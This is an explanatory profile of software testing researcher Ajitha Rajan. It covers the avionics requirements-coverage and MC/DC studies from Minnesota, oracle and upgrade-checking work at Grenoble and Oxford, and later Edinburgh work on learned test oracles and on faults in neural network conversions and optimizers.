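# Ajitha Rajan: from software testing research in Minnesota to testing AI in Edinburgh

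## Who is Ajitha Rajan, and what path led to Edinburgh?

Ajitha Rajan is a computer scientist who studies how to test software, especially software whose failure could hurt people. Rajan holds the Personal Chair of Software Testing and Verification at the University of Edinburgh's School of Informatics (a personal chair is a professorship created for one particular academic). Rajan's university page also lists the role of Director of Research for the school. Current work includes automated testing of self-driving vehicles and of the compilers that turn AI models into runnable code. Rajan also works on biomedical AI, including models that estimate how long cancer patients will survive and methods for explaining a model's analysis of a scan.

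Rajan did a doctorate on avionics software, then held research posts on subjects such as home heating and power grids.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2002 | BTech in Information Technology, University of Madras |
| 2007 | MSc in Computer Science, University of Minnesota |
| August 2009 | PhD in Computer Science, University of Minnesota, under Mats Heimdahl |
| About 2009 to 2012 | Research posts at the Laboratoire d'Informatique de Grenoble and at Oxford |
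| December 2012 | Lecturer and Chancellor's Fellow, University of Edinburgh |
| Date unclear | Reader, the rank below professor |
| August 2024 | Professor |

The University of Edinburgh's research portal gives August 2008 as the date of Rajan's doctorate, but the thesis is dated August 2009. Rajan's own page matches the thesis, so the portal is almost certainly wrong. Its text is also out of date, as it still describes Rajan as a Lecturer. Rajan's publication list, the University of Edinburgh's *Peer-Reviewed Publications*, includes a paper with Grenoble researchers from June 2009, two months before the date on the thesis. Rajan may well have started working with them before finishing the degree.

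Conference websites are slow to update job titles. ESEC/FSE 2023's *Ajitha Rajan*, a profile on a software engineering conference's site, lists Rajan as a Lecturer. ISSTA 2025's *Ajitha Rajan* and CGO 2026's *Ajitha Rajan* both list Rajan as a Reader from December 2012, but Rajan arrived then as a Lecturer. Somebody apparently changed the title without changing the date, so these profiles can't be used to date the promotion to Reader.

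A paper for the University of Edinburgh's *University Court* (2024) meeting of 17 June proposed that the Court, the university's governing body, create Rajan's professorship from 1 August. The paper does not name a holder, but by October the staff page *Prof Ajitha Rajan* (2024) listed Rajan as a professor.

### Tests, oracles and knowing when to stop

In software testing, a test case is a set of inputs to try, and a test oracle is whatever determines whether the program behaved correctly. Without an oracle, tests can run automatically, but nobody knows whether the program passed them. Suppose a program reads the position of a switch and controls a light, and the requirement is that the light is on whenever the switch is on. A test case is then a switch position or a series of positions. The oracle can be a person watching the light, or a few lines of code that compare the light's state with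 the requirement.

Adequacy is about when to stop testing. Testing a light only with its switch on would miss a fault that keeps it lit after someone turns the switch off, so a tester might call a set of tests adequate only if it tries both positions. A coverage metric expresses a rule like this as the share of the code, the model or the requirements that the tests have exercised.

A program with 30 on/off switches has 2^30 combinations of settings, just over a billion, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take more than 12 days. If the program remembers earlier inputs, their order matters too. Real control software has far too many cases to test them all, so somebody has to choose a small set of tests and justify the choice.

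Verification means checking that a program meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that the requirements describe what people actually wanted. The light shows how these can come apart. A program that keeps the light on forever satisfies the requirement above, which covers only the case where the switch is on. The program passes verification, and whoever pays the electricity bill would still reject it. (Engineers often use "validation" more loosely, for any checking of a finished system.)

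All of this gets expensive for safety-critical systems, such as aircraft or pacemakers, whose failure could kill or injure people or do severe damage. Even ordinary testing is slow. Rajan's lecture slides describe test suites with thousands of cases that can take days or weeks to run. Safety-critical software also stays in service for decades, and every upgrade raises the question of whether it is still safe. *PINCETTE* (2013), which Rajan co-wrote with Chockler, Denaro and colleagues, explains that companies usually check the whole system again after each change. It reports that this rechecking dominates the cost of maintenance, and cites an estimate of 40% to 70% of life-cycle costs. In some cases, it adds, companies skimp on the checks because full ones cost too much.

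### Grenoble: an oracle for a house that keeps changing

At Grenoble, Rajan worked on test oracles for systems that change while they are running. In an automated home, for example, someone might carry a portable heater out of the room, or bring in a tablet that can play video, which the software has to connect to on the fly. An oracle that checks only the final output can miss errors that occur earlier in the run, so Rajan and four co-authors proposed oracles that monitor the system throughout. Their paper, *Assertion-Based Test Oracles for Home Automation Systems*, appeared in the proceedings of the *7th International Workshop on Model-based Methodologies for Pervasive and Embedded Software*, edited by Botterweck, Lamb and Fernandes (2010).

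Their example is a simulated temperature controller. If the room is less than 10 degrees from its target, one heater should run. Between 10 and 20 degrees, up to three should run, and above 20, all of them should. A display shows how many are on. The team used a notation called the Java Modeling Language to write these rules as assertions, which are statements that must be true at a given point in a program. A tool then translates the assertions into checks that run alongside the program.

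Deciding where to put the checks is difficult. The platform under the controller calls one piece of code whenever a heater appears and another whenever one disappears, so the team attached assertions to both, and every change in the room triggers a check. The rules about heaters apply only once that code has finished, because when a heater disappears, the number running is briefly wrong until the program switches on a replacement. An assertion that also applied before the update would raise a false alarm.

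To find out whether the oracles caught faults, the team made 25 mutants, copies of the controller with one deliberate fault each. A tool called TOBIAS generated 135 tests. Each began with three to five heaters and some combination of room and target temperatures, then added or removed a heater or changed the temperature partway through. Assertions failed on 23 of the 25 mutants, meaning the oracles had caught those faults. They missed the other two because none of the 135 tests reached the situations where those faults lay. When the team wrote tests for those situations by hand, the oracles caught both faults.

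The evaluation, which the authors call preliminary, covers one small simulated service with faults they planted themselves, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond that example. The notation also could not directly express rules that depend on history, such as treating a heater differently if it had been in the room before.

A deeper limit is that an oracle is itself a specification and can be wrong in the same ways as any other. Testers had to make sure by hand that the assertions were complete and correct, and the published ones contain a mistake. When the difference is exactly 20 degrees, one assertion requires every heater to run, while another normally rules out switching on a heater that has just arrived.

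### Oxford: checking only what changed

Rajan's profiles list the Oxford post without dates, but the papers suggest it followed Grenoble. The 2013 PINCETTE paper still lists Rajan at Oxford, although the Edinburgh lectureship had begun the previous December. PINCETTE was a European research project on upgrades to networked software. It ran from July 2010 to June 2013 with 2.8 million euros from the EU. Rajan's time at Oxford may not match the project's dates.

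Farries and Rajan explained the problem for a general computing audience in *ERCIM News* in 2012. London's power grid has more than 4,000 medium-voltage substations, each with software in its controllers. An upgrade might fix a bug or improve efficiency, but nobody can switch off the grid to test it, and running old and new versions side by side can itself cause an outage. Most checking tools made this harder because they dealt with one version of a program at a time and couldn't use the fact that the previous version worked.

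PINCETTE started from that fact. If the existing version is safe, engineers need to check only the parts that an upgrade changes and whatever those parts affect. Some of the project's tools did this by static analysis, which examines code without running it, and others by dynamic analysis, which observes the program as it runs. Static analysis can cover every possible run but tends to raise false alarms, while dynamic analysis gives exact results but only for the runs it observes.

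The project tried to combine them. An Oxford tool called a slicer cut a program down to the part relevant to a change, and a tool from the University of Milano-Bicocca then monitored that smaller program as it ran. Oxford also built DeltaCheck, a static tool that looks for errors such as division by zero or reading past the end of an array. Chockler and colleagues report running it on the Linux kernel, which had 13.9 million lines of code.

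That run shows that the method could handle a very large program, but it is weaker evidence that upgrades became safer or cheaper. Farries and Rajan had set out to cut the cost and time of upgrades by several orders of magnitude. The 2013 paper reports "dramatic improvements" for one of the tools but gives no figure, and trials with industry were still under way. Those trials used ABB's power-grid software, control software for maintaining the ITER fusion reactor, and Israel Aerospace Industries' software for cameras on unmanned aircraft.

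The approach also depends heavily on its premise, so any fault already in the old version that the upgrade does not touch will remain. It is hard to tell how much of this was Rajan's own work, because the paper has twelve authors and no breakdown of their contributions. Rajan returned to the subject as sole author in a 2015 book chapter on measuring how a change affects a program's behaviour.

Oxford was also a partner in CESAR, a much larger European project on safety-related embedded systems, the computers built into machines such as cars, trains and aircraft. It had 55 partners from 10 countries between March 2009 and June 2012, according to *CESAR*, the book on its results edited by Rajan and Wahl (2013). Companies in these industries had accumulated many design and checking tools that did not work together. CESAR's main solution was a "Reference Technology Platform", a common base that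 each company could adapt and connect its own tools to. The project also worked on stating requirements in a standard form, and on building systems from reusable components so that engineers could infer a system's reliability from the specifications of its components.

The editors had to turn separate reports from aerospace, automotive, automation and railway teams into something an outsider could use. In their preface, they optimistically present a de facto European standard as a by-product of the platform. The University of Oxford's project page for *Cost-efficient methods and processes for safety relevant embedded systems* gives the more modest aim of helping to establish such standards. It also lists a target of level 6 on the nine-level scale engineers use for a technology's maturity, which usually means a prototype working in realistic conditions, some way short of a product in everyday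 use.

### Editorial work and awards

Rajan has been at Edinburgh since the end of 2012. Rajan received Facebook research awards in 2018 and 2019, according to the profile *Ajitha Rajan* on the University of Edinburgh's assistive autonomy site, and held a Royal Society Industry Fellowship from 2022 to 2025, according to Rajan's own page. Rajan is an associate editor of *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology*, one of the field's main journals, and has co-edited a theme issue on safe AI for the Royal Society. SEFM's *Committees* page lists Rajan and Adrian Francalanza of the University of Malta as programme chairs of the 2026 conference on software engineering and formal methods, so they are responsible for selecting its papers. In 2025 Rajan won a distinguished reviewer award at ISSTA, a leading conference on software testing.

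In July 2024 SICSA, a consortium of Scotland's university computing departments, named Rajan its best supervisor of the year after nominations from doctoral students. One of them, who had come from biology with little computer science, credited Rajan with providing reading lists and regular check-ins through the first year, the University of Edinburgh (2024) reported. Rajan called the nomination "the most cherished recognition in my career". Rajan's page lists ten former doctoral students for whom Rajan was the primary supervisor. The first on the list worked on compiling and running test suites faster, and the last on designing proteins.

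## What did the Minnesota research on requirements-based testing find?

Rajan's doctoral thesis dealt with a gap in how engineers test avionics software. For safety-critical systems they prefer requirements-based, or black-box, testing, in which testers derive tests from what the software has to do, without looking at its code. But they decided whether they had enough tests by measuring how much of the code the tests exercised. If a programmer forgets to build a function, there is no code for it, so the tests can exercise every line of the program without revealing that the function is missing.

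In *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing*, Whalen, Rajan and colleagues (2006) describe two further problems. A low score is hard to interpret, because the tests may be weak, the requirements may be incomplete, or the program may do things nobody asked for. Testers also can't get a score until they have a program or a working model to run, which may be late in the project. Until then they relied on engineering judgment. Heimdahl, Whalen and colleagues (2006) told NASA in *Testing Strategies for Model-Based Development* that there was "no objective notion of requirements coverage".

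The Minnesota group and the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins tried to supply one. Rockwell Collins engineers co-wrote the early papers, and most of the case studies used the company's cockpit software. NASA's Langley Research Center funded the first work. Two other NASA centers and the L-3 Titan Group, part of the defense contractor L-3, provided later funding. Michael Whalen, then at Rockwell Collins, is first author of the 2006 metrics paper, and Rajan is first author of three papers from 2008.

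### Three ways to cover a requirement

The group's running example comes from a flight guidance system, which compares an aircraft's position, speed and altitude with the desired values and computes pitch and roll commands to reduce the difference. A flight director displays this guidance to the pilot. One requirement is that the flight director turns on when the pilot engages the autopilot.

Requirements coverage, the weakest of the group's metrics, needs only one test per requirement, in which that requirement holds. The flight director requirement is an if-then statement, which counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. A test that leaves the autopilot off throughout makes the "if" part false, so it passes even if the aircraft's flight director never works.

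Antecedent coverage adds that the "if" part (the antecedent) must come true at least once, so the tester has to engage the autopilot. That works for the simple wording above. The version that the group gave to its tools is more complicated, because it describes a change from one moment to the next:

G((¬FD ∧ ¬AP) → X(AP → FD))

This is linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about behavior through time. FD means that the flight director is on, AP that the autopilot is engaged, G "at every moment" and X "at the next moment". The formula means that whenever both are off, if the autopilot is engaged at the next moment, the flight director must also be on then. The outer "if" part now requires only that both are off. The do-nothing test never touches either, so it makes that part true and satisfies antecedent coverage as well.

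The strongest metric, Unique First Cause (UFC) coverage, rules this out with an idea from MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome on its own. Makers of the most critical airborne software must show that their tests achieve MC/DC to get certification.

To show that A matters in the decision "A or B", a tester has to keep B off while switching A on and off, because the result is always true when B is on. Showing that B matters requires keeping A off in the same way. The three tests needed are therefore A alone, B alone and neither. A tester who tried only "both on" and "neither" would see both possible results, but would not notice if the programmer had written "A and B" by mistake.

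UFC coverage applies this to requirements, where a test is a series of steps. A test covers a condition only if that condition is what first makes the requirement true. If the requirement is "eventually a or b", and a becomes true at step 2 and b at step 5, the test covers a but not b.

For the flight director formula, the UFC rules produce four obligations, which are specific situations the tests must include. In one of them, which a sensible engineer would have tested from the start, both devices are off, and at the next moment the autopilot is engaged and the flight director is on.

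Formulas like this describe runs that go on forever, but tests have to stop. Whalen and his co-authors therefore also defined a looser version of UFC, which accepts a test that is long enough to show a condition's effect, even if the test ends before the whole requirement can be evaluated.

### A model checker as a test writer

Writing hundreds of such tests by hand would be slow, so the group used a model checker, a program that searches every state a model can reach for a violation of some claim. When it finds one, it outputs the sequence of inputs that leads to it.

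To get the flight director test, the group would give the model checker a claim that should be false, namely that the situation in the obligation never happens. The model checker then finds a run in which it does happen, and that run is the test. If the claim is true, no such test exists.

Whalen and colleagues tried this on a close-to-production model of a flight guidance system with 293 requirements. They generated one set of tests for each metric, ran the tests on the model, and measured how much of the model each set exercised.

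| Metric | Tests | Time to generate | Decision coverage of the model | MC/DC coverage of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 293 | 3 minutes | 46.42% | 0.32% |
| Antecedent | 293 | 14 minutes | 85.75% | 23.87% |
| UFC | 715 | 35 minutes | 83.02% | 53.53% |

(Decision coverage only requires each decision to come out both true and false.)

The 0.32% result shows the problem with the do-nothing test on a large scale. Most of the requirements had the form "if A happens, B must follow", and the easiest way for the model checker to satisfy them was usually to keep A from happening. UFC tests did much better, though their decision coverage was slightly lower than that of the antecedent tests. The group attributed this difference to luck, because the model checker can give any value to a variable that a requirement doesn't mention, and the values it picked for the antecedent tests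 happened to exercise more decisions.

Even tests that satisfied UFC left almost half of the MC/DC obligations unmet, partly because many requirements used shorthand from inside the model, such as a single name for a condition that depended on six other variables. The tests only had to make that condition true in one way, so they skipped the logic behind it. When the group added a requirement defining the condition, UFC coverage required 13 more tests. The low score was therefore a sign that the requirements were incomplete, which is how the group wanted to use such scores.

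The UFC rules had produced 887 obligations. The model checker proved that no test could meet the other 172, which means some part of a requirement made no difference to whether the requirement held.

This can happen with the flight director formula. Another of its four obligations requires a run that starts with the flight director on and the autopilot off, and a moment later has the autopilot engaged and the flight director off. The requirement allows this because it covers only cases where both start off. But if the software always keeps the flight director on while the autopilot is engaged, the run is impossible. The engineers could then have left out the "both are off" condition and written a simpler, stricter requirement.

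Many of the 172 cases similarly arose because the software did more than the requirements asked. Others exposed unknown weaknesses in the requirements, and the paper calls the number of cases "startling". An earlier project had already proved that the model met all 293 requirements, but that proof could not show whether the requirements were good.

### Using coverage to find missing requirements

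The group then turned this into a method for checking requirements. Rajan, Heimdahl and Kurt Woodham of L-3 generated UFC tests for five avionics systems and measured the tests' MC/DC coverage of each model. They reported the results in *Assessing Requirements Quality Through Requirements Coverage*, a short paper for a 2008 NASA workshop. On three systems the tests fell 10% to 20% short of the achievable coverage, which is unsurprising because a model contains details that the requirements leave out.

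Coverage was very poor on the other two systems. One lacked many requirements. The other had good requirements, but their structure hid how complicated they were, so UFC coverage was too easy to achieve. A low score could therefore mean either missing requirements or a weakness in the metric, and finding out which required a close look.

They also tried the reverse, generating tests from the model and measuring how well the tests covered the requirements. The tests came close to full coverage on four systems but reached only 30% of the achievable coverage on the fifth, and the team had not worked out why.

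### Do the tests find faults?

Coverage is only a stand-in for finding faults, which is what testers care about. Another 2008 study looked at faults in conformance testing, which checks that code generated from a model behaves as the model does. In this kind of testing, the model can serve as the test oracle, and realism matters less than when people check the model against what users need. For checking against users' needs, Heimdahl and colleagues had wanted no tests in which an aircraft must "fly upside-down, backwards, below sea level".

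Rajan, Whalen and colleagues (2008), in *Requirements Coverage as an Adequacy Measure for Conformance Testing*, found that requirements coverage was a poor replacement for model coverage but a useful addition to it. Tests that achieved MC/DC on the model generally found more faults than tests that achieved UFC on the requirements, though the results were often close. Tests that achieved both found more faults than tests that achieved MC/DC alone, but some of that gain may come from running more tests.

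The most demanding evaluation of the three metrics came in 2010, after Rajan had moved to Grenoble. In *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing*, a sequel that shares the 2006 paper's main title, Staats, Whalen and colleagues asked whether tests that satisfy a metric find more faults than random tests. This is a low bar, but a metric that fails it gives a tester very little information.

They used four avionics systems. Two manage what appears on cockpit displays, and two handle an aircraft's vertical and lateral guidance. For each system they made 600 single-fault mutants. They trimmed redundant tests from each generated set, then compared it with random tests of about the same total length. These are the average shares of mutants that each set caught, with the matching random tests in brackets:

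| System | Requirements | Antecedent | UFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display manager 1 | 77.8% (78.7%) | 78.6% (78.7%) | 88.0% (81.6%) |
| Display manager 2 | 0.0% (1.60%) | 0.0% (1.29%) | 5.41% (9.42%) |
| Lateral guidance | 17.1% (49.8%) | 59.0% (62.1%) | 85.2% (82.7%) |
| Vertical guidance | 22.4% (26.6%) | 46.9% (42.5%) | 81.5% (72.2%) |

UFC tests beat random tests on three of the four systems and did worse on the fourth. Tests for requirements coverage, one of the two weaker metrics, did worse than random tests on all four. According to the paper's text, so did tests for the other, antecedent coverage, but the paper's figures show them ahead of random tests on the vertical guidance system.

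The model checker is part of the reason. It generates the simplest test that satisfies an obligation, often leaving every input at its default, whereas a random test at least exercises the system. For display manager 2, all the tests it generated for requirements coverage were identical, so a single test "covered" every requirement. A human expert would almost certainly have written better tests, but Staats and colleagues wanted to know whether a good score guarantees good tests, and a tool that does only the minimum is a fair way to check that.

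UFC failed on display manager 2 because of how the system's requirements were written. Many of them compared a variable with the sum of two numbers, each of which depended on a separate list of cases. A requirement in this form contains no complicated decisions, so simple tests are enough to achieve UFC coverage. Listing every combination of cases in full would leave the meaning unchanged, but UFC coverage would then need more tests, and more demanding ones. The paper recommends UFC coverage only where the requirements aren't written in a way that hides their complexity, and calls this "a rather weak conclusion".

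### The same logic with a different score

MC/DC has the same weakness, which is more worrying because certification depends on it. Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl showed in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage* (2008) that rewriting a program without changing what it does can make MC/DC far easier to achieve. The paper, presented at the software engineering conference ICSE, was an ACM Distinguished Paper.

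Its example is a program with three on/off inputs. Such a program could control an alarm that, when armed, sounds if sensor 1 or sensor 2 trips. A programmer can write this as one expression, "(sensor 1 or sensor 2) and armed", or in two steps, first storing the result of "sensor 1 or sensor 2" and then combining that result with "armed". The two versions always behave identically.

Now suppose the "or" is a mistake, and the alarm should sound only when both sensors trip. The first four tests below achieve MC/DC on the split version:

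| Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Armed | Program as written | Correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | No | Silent | Silent |
| Off | On | No | Silent | Silent |
| Off | Off | Yes | Silent | Silent |
| On | On | Yes | Sounds | Sounds |
| On | Off | Yes | Sounds | Silent |

None of those four tests reveals the mistake. The first two show that each sensor affects the stored result, which is enough for MC/DC on the split version, but the alarm is unarmed, so the stored result has no effect. In the single expression, a sensor counts as tested only if it changes the final result, so the tester has to include the fifth test, which exposes the mistake.

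Rajan and colleagues measured this effect on six avionics systems, preparing a split and a merged version of each. They generated tests that reached the maximum possible MC/DC on the split version, then ran them on the merged one. On average, the tests reached only 70.5% of the achievable coverage on the merged version.

The worst case was a display manager made up almost entirely of complex on/off logic, where coverage fell to 13.6%. Its split version needed 23 tests, while the merged version needed 463. Coverage barely changed on two toy examples, which the researchers take as a warning against experimenting on toy examples. Coverage dropped on all six systems, though six is a small sample.

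Merging also revealed conditions that could never affect the program's behavior. In one flight guidance model, tests could meet 91.2% of the MC/DC obligations for the split version but only 41.9% for the merged version. Many of the obligations they could not meet there involved such conditions.

Programmers often split up logic for good reasons, such as readability. Graphical modeling tools such as Simulink, which is common in avionics, build programs from simple blocks and measured MC/DC block by block. An engineer could therefore end up with the weak form of MC/DC without trying to cheat.

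The ICSE paper measured only coverage. In a follow-up the same year, *On MC/DC and implementation structure*, Heimdahl, Whalen and Rajan (2008) tested fault finding on five industrial systems. In *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016) then repeated both experiments more rigorously on four Rockwell Collins systems. They generated 100 sets of tests for each version of each system and used between 912 and 8,145 mutants per system. The table gives the median number of tests and the median share of mutants caught when the oracle checked only the program's outputs.

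| System | Tests, split | Tests, merged | Faults found, split | Faults found, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display manager 1 | 27 | 450 | 1.46% | 67.78% |
| Display manager 2 | 69 | 250 | 85.04% | 88.81% |
| Lateral guidance | 28 | 63 | 61.02% | 74.94% |
| Vertical guidance | 68 | 334 | 51.22% | 85.60% |

On display manager 1, a set of tests could achieve the maximum possible coverage under the avionics industry's strictest criterion and still miss more than 98% of the faults. On display manager 2, fault detection suffered only slightly.

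The merged versions needed more tests, and more tests usually find more faults. To control for this, the researchers reduced the merged version's test set to the size of the split version's and ran both sets on the split program. On display manager 1, the 27 tests designed for the merged version caught 25% of the mutants, while the 27 designed for the split version caught 1.46%. The number of tests therefore explains only part of the difference.

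The result reversed when the oracle checked every internal variable as well as the outputs. The split version's tests then did slightly better on all four systems, and on display manager 1 they rose from 1.46% to 72.28%. The tests had already been triggering faults, but the effects never reached an output. Checking every variable is rarely practical, because someone would have to specify the right value for each one, and display manager 1 has 576. In *Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2013), which Rajan did not co-write, Whalen, Gay and colleagues had already proposed a stricter criterion to deal with these hidden effects.

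Gay and colleagues warn that developers have an economic incentive to "cheat", since splitting up the logic makes certification cheaper. They recommend measuring MC/DC on the merged version, even if programmers keep a split one because it is easier to read. The split version may still be better for running the tests. For display manager 1, tests designed for the merged version caught 75% of mutants when run on the split version, up from 68%.

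## How did Rajan's testing research move from avionics code to AI software?

The avionics software in the Minnesota studies came with formal requirements and a precise model, which most software lacks. At Edinburgh, Rajan moved to programs without either, and eventually to neural networks, which do tasks that nobody can define with a formula, such as recognizing a pedestrian in a picture. The route was not direct, and the University of Edinburgh's list of Rajan's papers also includes work on Android apps, blockchain contracts and the energy that programs use. But much of the research dealt with the practical problems of running tests quickly and telling whether a run was correct.

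A graphics processor (GPU) can speed up testing by running many tests at once, because its many small cores apply the same instructions to different data, and a set of tests runs one program on many inputs. Rajan and three co-authors published a paper on this at the software engineering conference ASE in 2014. At ISSTA in 2017, Vanya Yaneva, Rajan and Christophe Dubach presented a method that used a compiler to help run tests of embedded software on GPUs. This works best when the tests follow similar paths through the program. When the paths diverge, cores that share instructions have to wait for each other, which reduces the speedup. By 2019 the group was also measuring how well tests exercise programs written for GPUs, the hardware that runs most neural networks.

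### Training a network to judge test runs

Running thousands of tests at once is of little use if a person still has to check every result. In *Supervised Learning over Test Executions as a Test Oracle*, Tsimpourlas, Rajan and Allamanis (2020) trained a neural network to check them. Facebook funded this line of work with a small feasibility award in 2018 and a full award in 2019.

The network learns from execution traces, records of what a program did during a run. A developer labels a small fraction of the traces "pass" or "fail", and the network looks for patterns that separate the two. For example, a program might need to open a file, write to it and close it. If failing runs tend to skip the last step, the network can learn to detect this without anyone writing down the rule. It could also learn an irrelevant pattern that happens to be common in failing runs.

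In this early work on C programs, the traces contained function calls and their arguments and were at most 100 lines long. They lacked the detail needed to catch concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other. These bugs are common in Go, a programming language from Google that makes it easy to run many small tasks at once.

For example, a program might start five tasks, each meant to double one number from the list 1 to 5. If all five read the same variable while the main program is still changing it, they might all get 5. The program then outputs 10 five times instead of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. It doesn't crash, and the next run may be correct.

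In *Go-Oracle*, Tsimpourlas, Peng and colleagues (2024) recorded much richer traces, including when each task started, stopped or waited, and on which processor. They collected 203 traces from eight open-source projects, including Kubernetes and Docker, and used them to train a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. In each run, they trained it on seven projects and tested it on the eighth.

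The network recognized 86% to 100% of the failing runs, depending on the project, and missed eight out of 123 overall. It recognized only about 64% of passing runs on average, and only a third of those on the database CockroachDB. The researchers blame a shortage of passing examples, of which they had only 80.

That weakness matters because most test runs in a working project pass. If 10 out of 1,000 runs failed, the network would catch about nine of them at these rates, but it would also flag more than 350 passing runs. Developers would have far fewer runs to inspect, but only about one in 40 of those would be a real failure.

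Tsimpourlas and colleagues also compared Go-Oracle with three existing bug detectors on a benchmark of 103 bugs. Go-Oracle missed two, while the best detector missed 26. But the comparison leaves out false alarms, so a tool that called every run a failure would have missed none. The training labels came from existing detectors, so any bug they overlooked would have counted as a pass.

Three developers at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, rated how hard it was to judge the same tests by hand. One found most of them very easy to judge, but all three said the work took too long and that they would prefer Go-Oracle. The evidence is encouraging but weak, because two of the paper's authors work at ByteDance and the developers based their preference on the tool's reported accuracy rather than extended use.

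Labelled runs are hard to get, and newer research tries to do without them. In *Nexus* (2025), by a different group, language models work out the expected results from written requirements. A panel of four models then reviews them, with one focusing on the specification and another on unusual cases.

### Why the same network can give different answers

Rajan's group also began testing the software used to build and run neural networks. A trained image model is a series of mathematical operations and millions of numbers called weights. Developers build and train it in a deep learning framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. To run it on a phone or in a car, they may convert it to another framework, use a compiler to make it faster, and then load it onto a different type of chip. Each of these steps can unintentionally change what the model recognizes.

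Conversion can go wrong because frameworks store images differently. One may list the color channels last and another first, so the converter adds a step that rearranges the data. If the image is 224 by 224 pixels, the converter can swap height and width by mistake and still produce data of the right shape. The network then gets every picture flipped across its diagonal, with no error message.

Compilers make a model faster by merging operations. For example, multiplying by 4, adding 6, subtracting 2 and halving the result is the same as multiplying by 2 and adding 2. A mistake in the merging changes the answer, and even a correct merge can change it slightly because computers round their results. Different chips may also add the same numbers in a different order, which affects the rounding. These rounding differences rarely matter unless two labels are almost tied.

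Nikolaos Louloudakis, then one of Rajan's doctoral students, measured these effects with Rajan and two researchers from the University of Glasgow, Perry Gibson and José Cano. In *DeltaNN* (2023), they converted three image recognition networks (MobileNetV2, ResNet101 and InceptionV3) from each of four frameworks (PyTorch, TensorFlow, TensorFlow Lite and Keras) to each of the others, which made 36 conversions. Eleven failed, 15 produced a model that labelled some of the test images differently from the original (in one case, all of them), and ten produced a model that matched the original on every image.

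The team also tried different levels of compiler optimization and ran the models on four GPUs. Those choices changed the speed but not the labels, so conversion was by far the biggest problem in this study. All three networks are small and old by today's standards, and the error rates apply to the converters of 2023.

Chips and compilers can still cause problems. In related experiments, Louloudakis planted faults in the code that runs on the chip, much as the avionics studies had used mutants, and some of these faults considerably affected the models' answers. *SysNoise*, an independent study of more than 20 models, found that tiny mismatches between the system a model is trained on and the one it runs on can add up to a noticeable difference.

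### FetaFix: repairing a bad conversion

*Fault Localization for Buggy Deep Learning Framework Conversions in Image Recognition* (2023) describes the same four researchers' first attempt to trace these faults. Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues then built a tool to repair the faults. They described it in *FetaFix* (2023) and published a revised version of the paper in 2025.

They first identified six types of fault from 40 forum posts and bug reports about model conversions. Three involve how the image enters the network, and the others are in its layers. FetaFix checks for the first three by comparing the converted model's input settings with the original's.

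For faults inside the network, FetaFix separates the test images on which the two models agree from those on which they disagree. The first set shows what harmless internal differences normally look like. A layer is suspicious if its differences follow another pattern on the second set. FetaFix starts with the most suspicious layer and copies weights or settings from the original model, keeping a change only if the models then disagree on fewer images.

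The team tested it on the 15 conversions that had changed labels. These are six of them, with the share of 5,500 test images on which the converted model disagreed with the original:

| Conversion | Before | After | What FetaFix corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, Keras to PyTorch | 83.41% | 0% | Image preparation |
| MobileNetV2, Keras to TensorFlow Lite | 49.34% | 0.33% | Image preparation, weights |
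| ResNet101, TensorFlow Lite to Keras | 100% | 0% | Padding, extra outputs |
| ResNet101, TensorFlow to Keras | 34.85% | 0% | Input size and layout, padding |
| ResNet101, TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite | 2.70% | 2.70% | Nothing |
| InceptionV3, TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite | 4.36% | 0% | Weights |

FetaFix completely repaired 12 of the 15 models, improved two and failed on one. The 12 repaired models also matched the originals on a separate set of 10,000 images, which is good evidence that the repairs weren't specific to the first set.

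Some of the worst results came from how the images were prepared. Each framework has its own preparation steps, such as scaling the brightness of each pixel. Five conversions, with disagreement rates between 36% and 83%, needed only the original framework's steps instead of the new one's. An engineer could fairly call that a configuration mistake rather than a conversion bug, but it is easy to make when the new framework's official settings are the wrong ones.

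FetaFix flagged 755 possible faults and repaired 462 of them, though these were not 462 separate bugs. Of the repairs, 430 were to weights and related values, and Louloudakis and colleagues traced all 430 to the behavior of the conversion tools. Most of the faults it flagged but could not repair were harmless, such as padding that the converter had moved into a separate step.

### DiTOX: finding faults in an optimizer

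Many conversions go through ONNX, a common file format for neural networks. The ONNX Optimizer simplifies models in this format through 47 "passes", each of which makes one kind of change. In *DiTOX* (spelled "DiTOS" on Rajan's page), Louloudakis and Rajan (2025) checked whether the optimizer preserves the models' answers. They presented the work at a compiler conference in Sydney in January 2026.

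DiTOX runs a model before and after optimization. If the answers differ or the optimizer crashes, DiTOX applies the optimizer's passes one at a time to find the one responsible. Louloudakis and Rajan tried this on 130 publicly available models. With default settings, 12 crashed the optimizer or came out broken. Optimization changed the answers of 28 of the 93 image classifiers and 5 of the 30 models that locate objects in a picture. The seven text models were almost unaffected.

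The classifiers had a 30% failure rate, but their first-choice labels never changed. The differences were further down their ranked lists of guesses. For half of the 12 affected classifier designs, the difference in the top ten was 0.02%, or about one image in 5,000. The largest was 13%, for a version of ResNet50.

The changes to object locations may matter more, because a self-driving car must locate pedestrians as well as detect them. YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, kept the same top labels after optimization, but some of the boxes it drew around objects moved. On average, the overlap between an old box and its new one was about 85% of the total area the two covered.

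Louloudakis and Rajan traced most of the changed labels to the optimizer silently upgrading older models to a newer version of the format. Another cause was a pass that should merge two operations but sometimes replaced one of them with several new ones.

They reported 15 bugs, 14 of them new. Five of the 15 were in two passes already documented as not fully following the ONNX format, so fewer than 15 were unexpected. The optimizer's developers acknowledged the reports, but the paper does not record any fixes.

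### Two versions can agree and both be wrong

All three tools rely on differential testing, in which two versions of a program are run on the same inputs and checked for differences. This method can be used without a test oracle because nobody has to know the right answer.

Like PINCETTE's method, though, it can miss faults that were already in the original. If a model mislabels 25% of images, a perfect conversion will mislabel the same images and have a 0% disagreement rate. And if a conversion happened to correct some of the original's mistakes, FetaFix could treat the corrections as faults and undo them. The team did check its repaired models against the correct labels, and found no case in which a repair had made a correct answer wrong.

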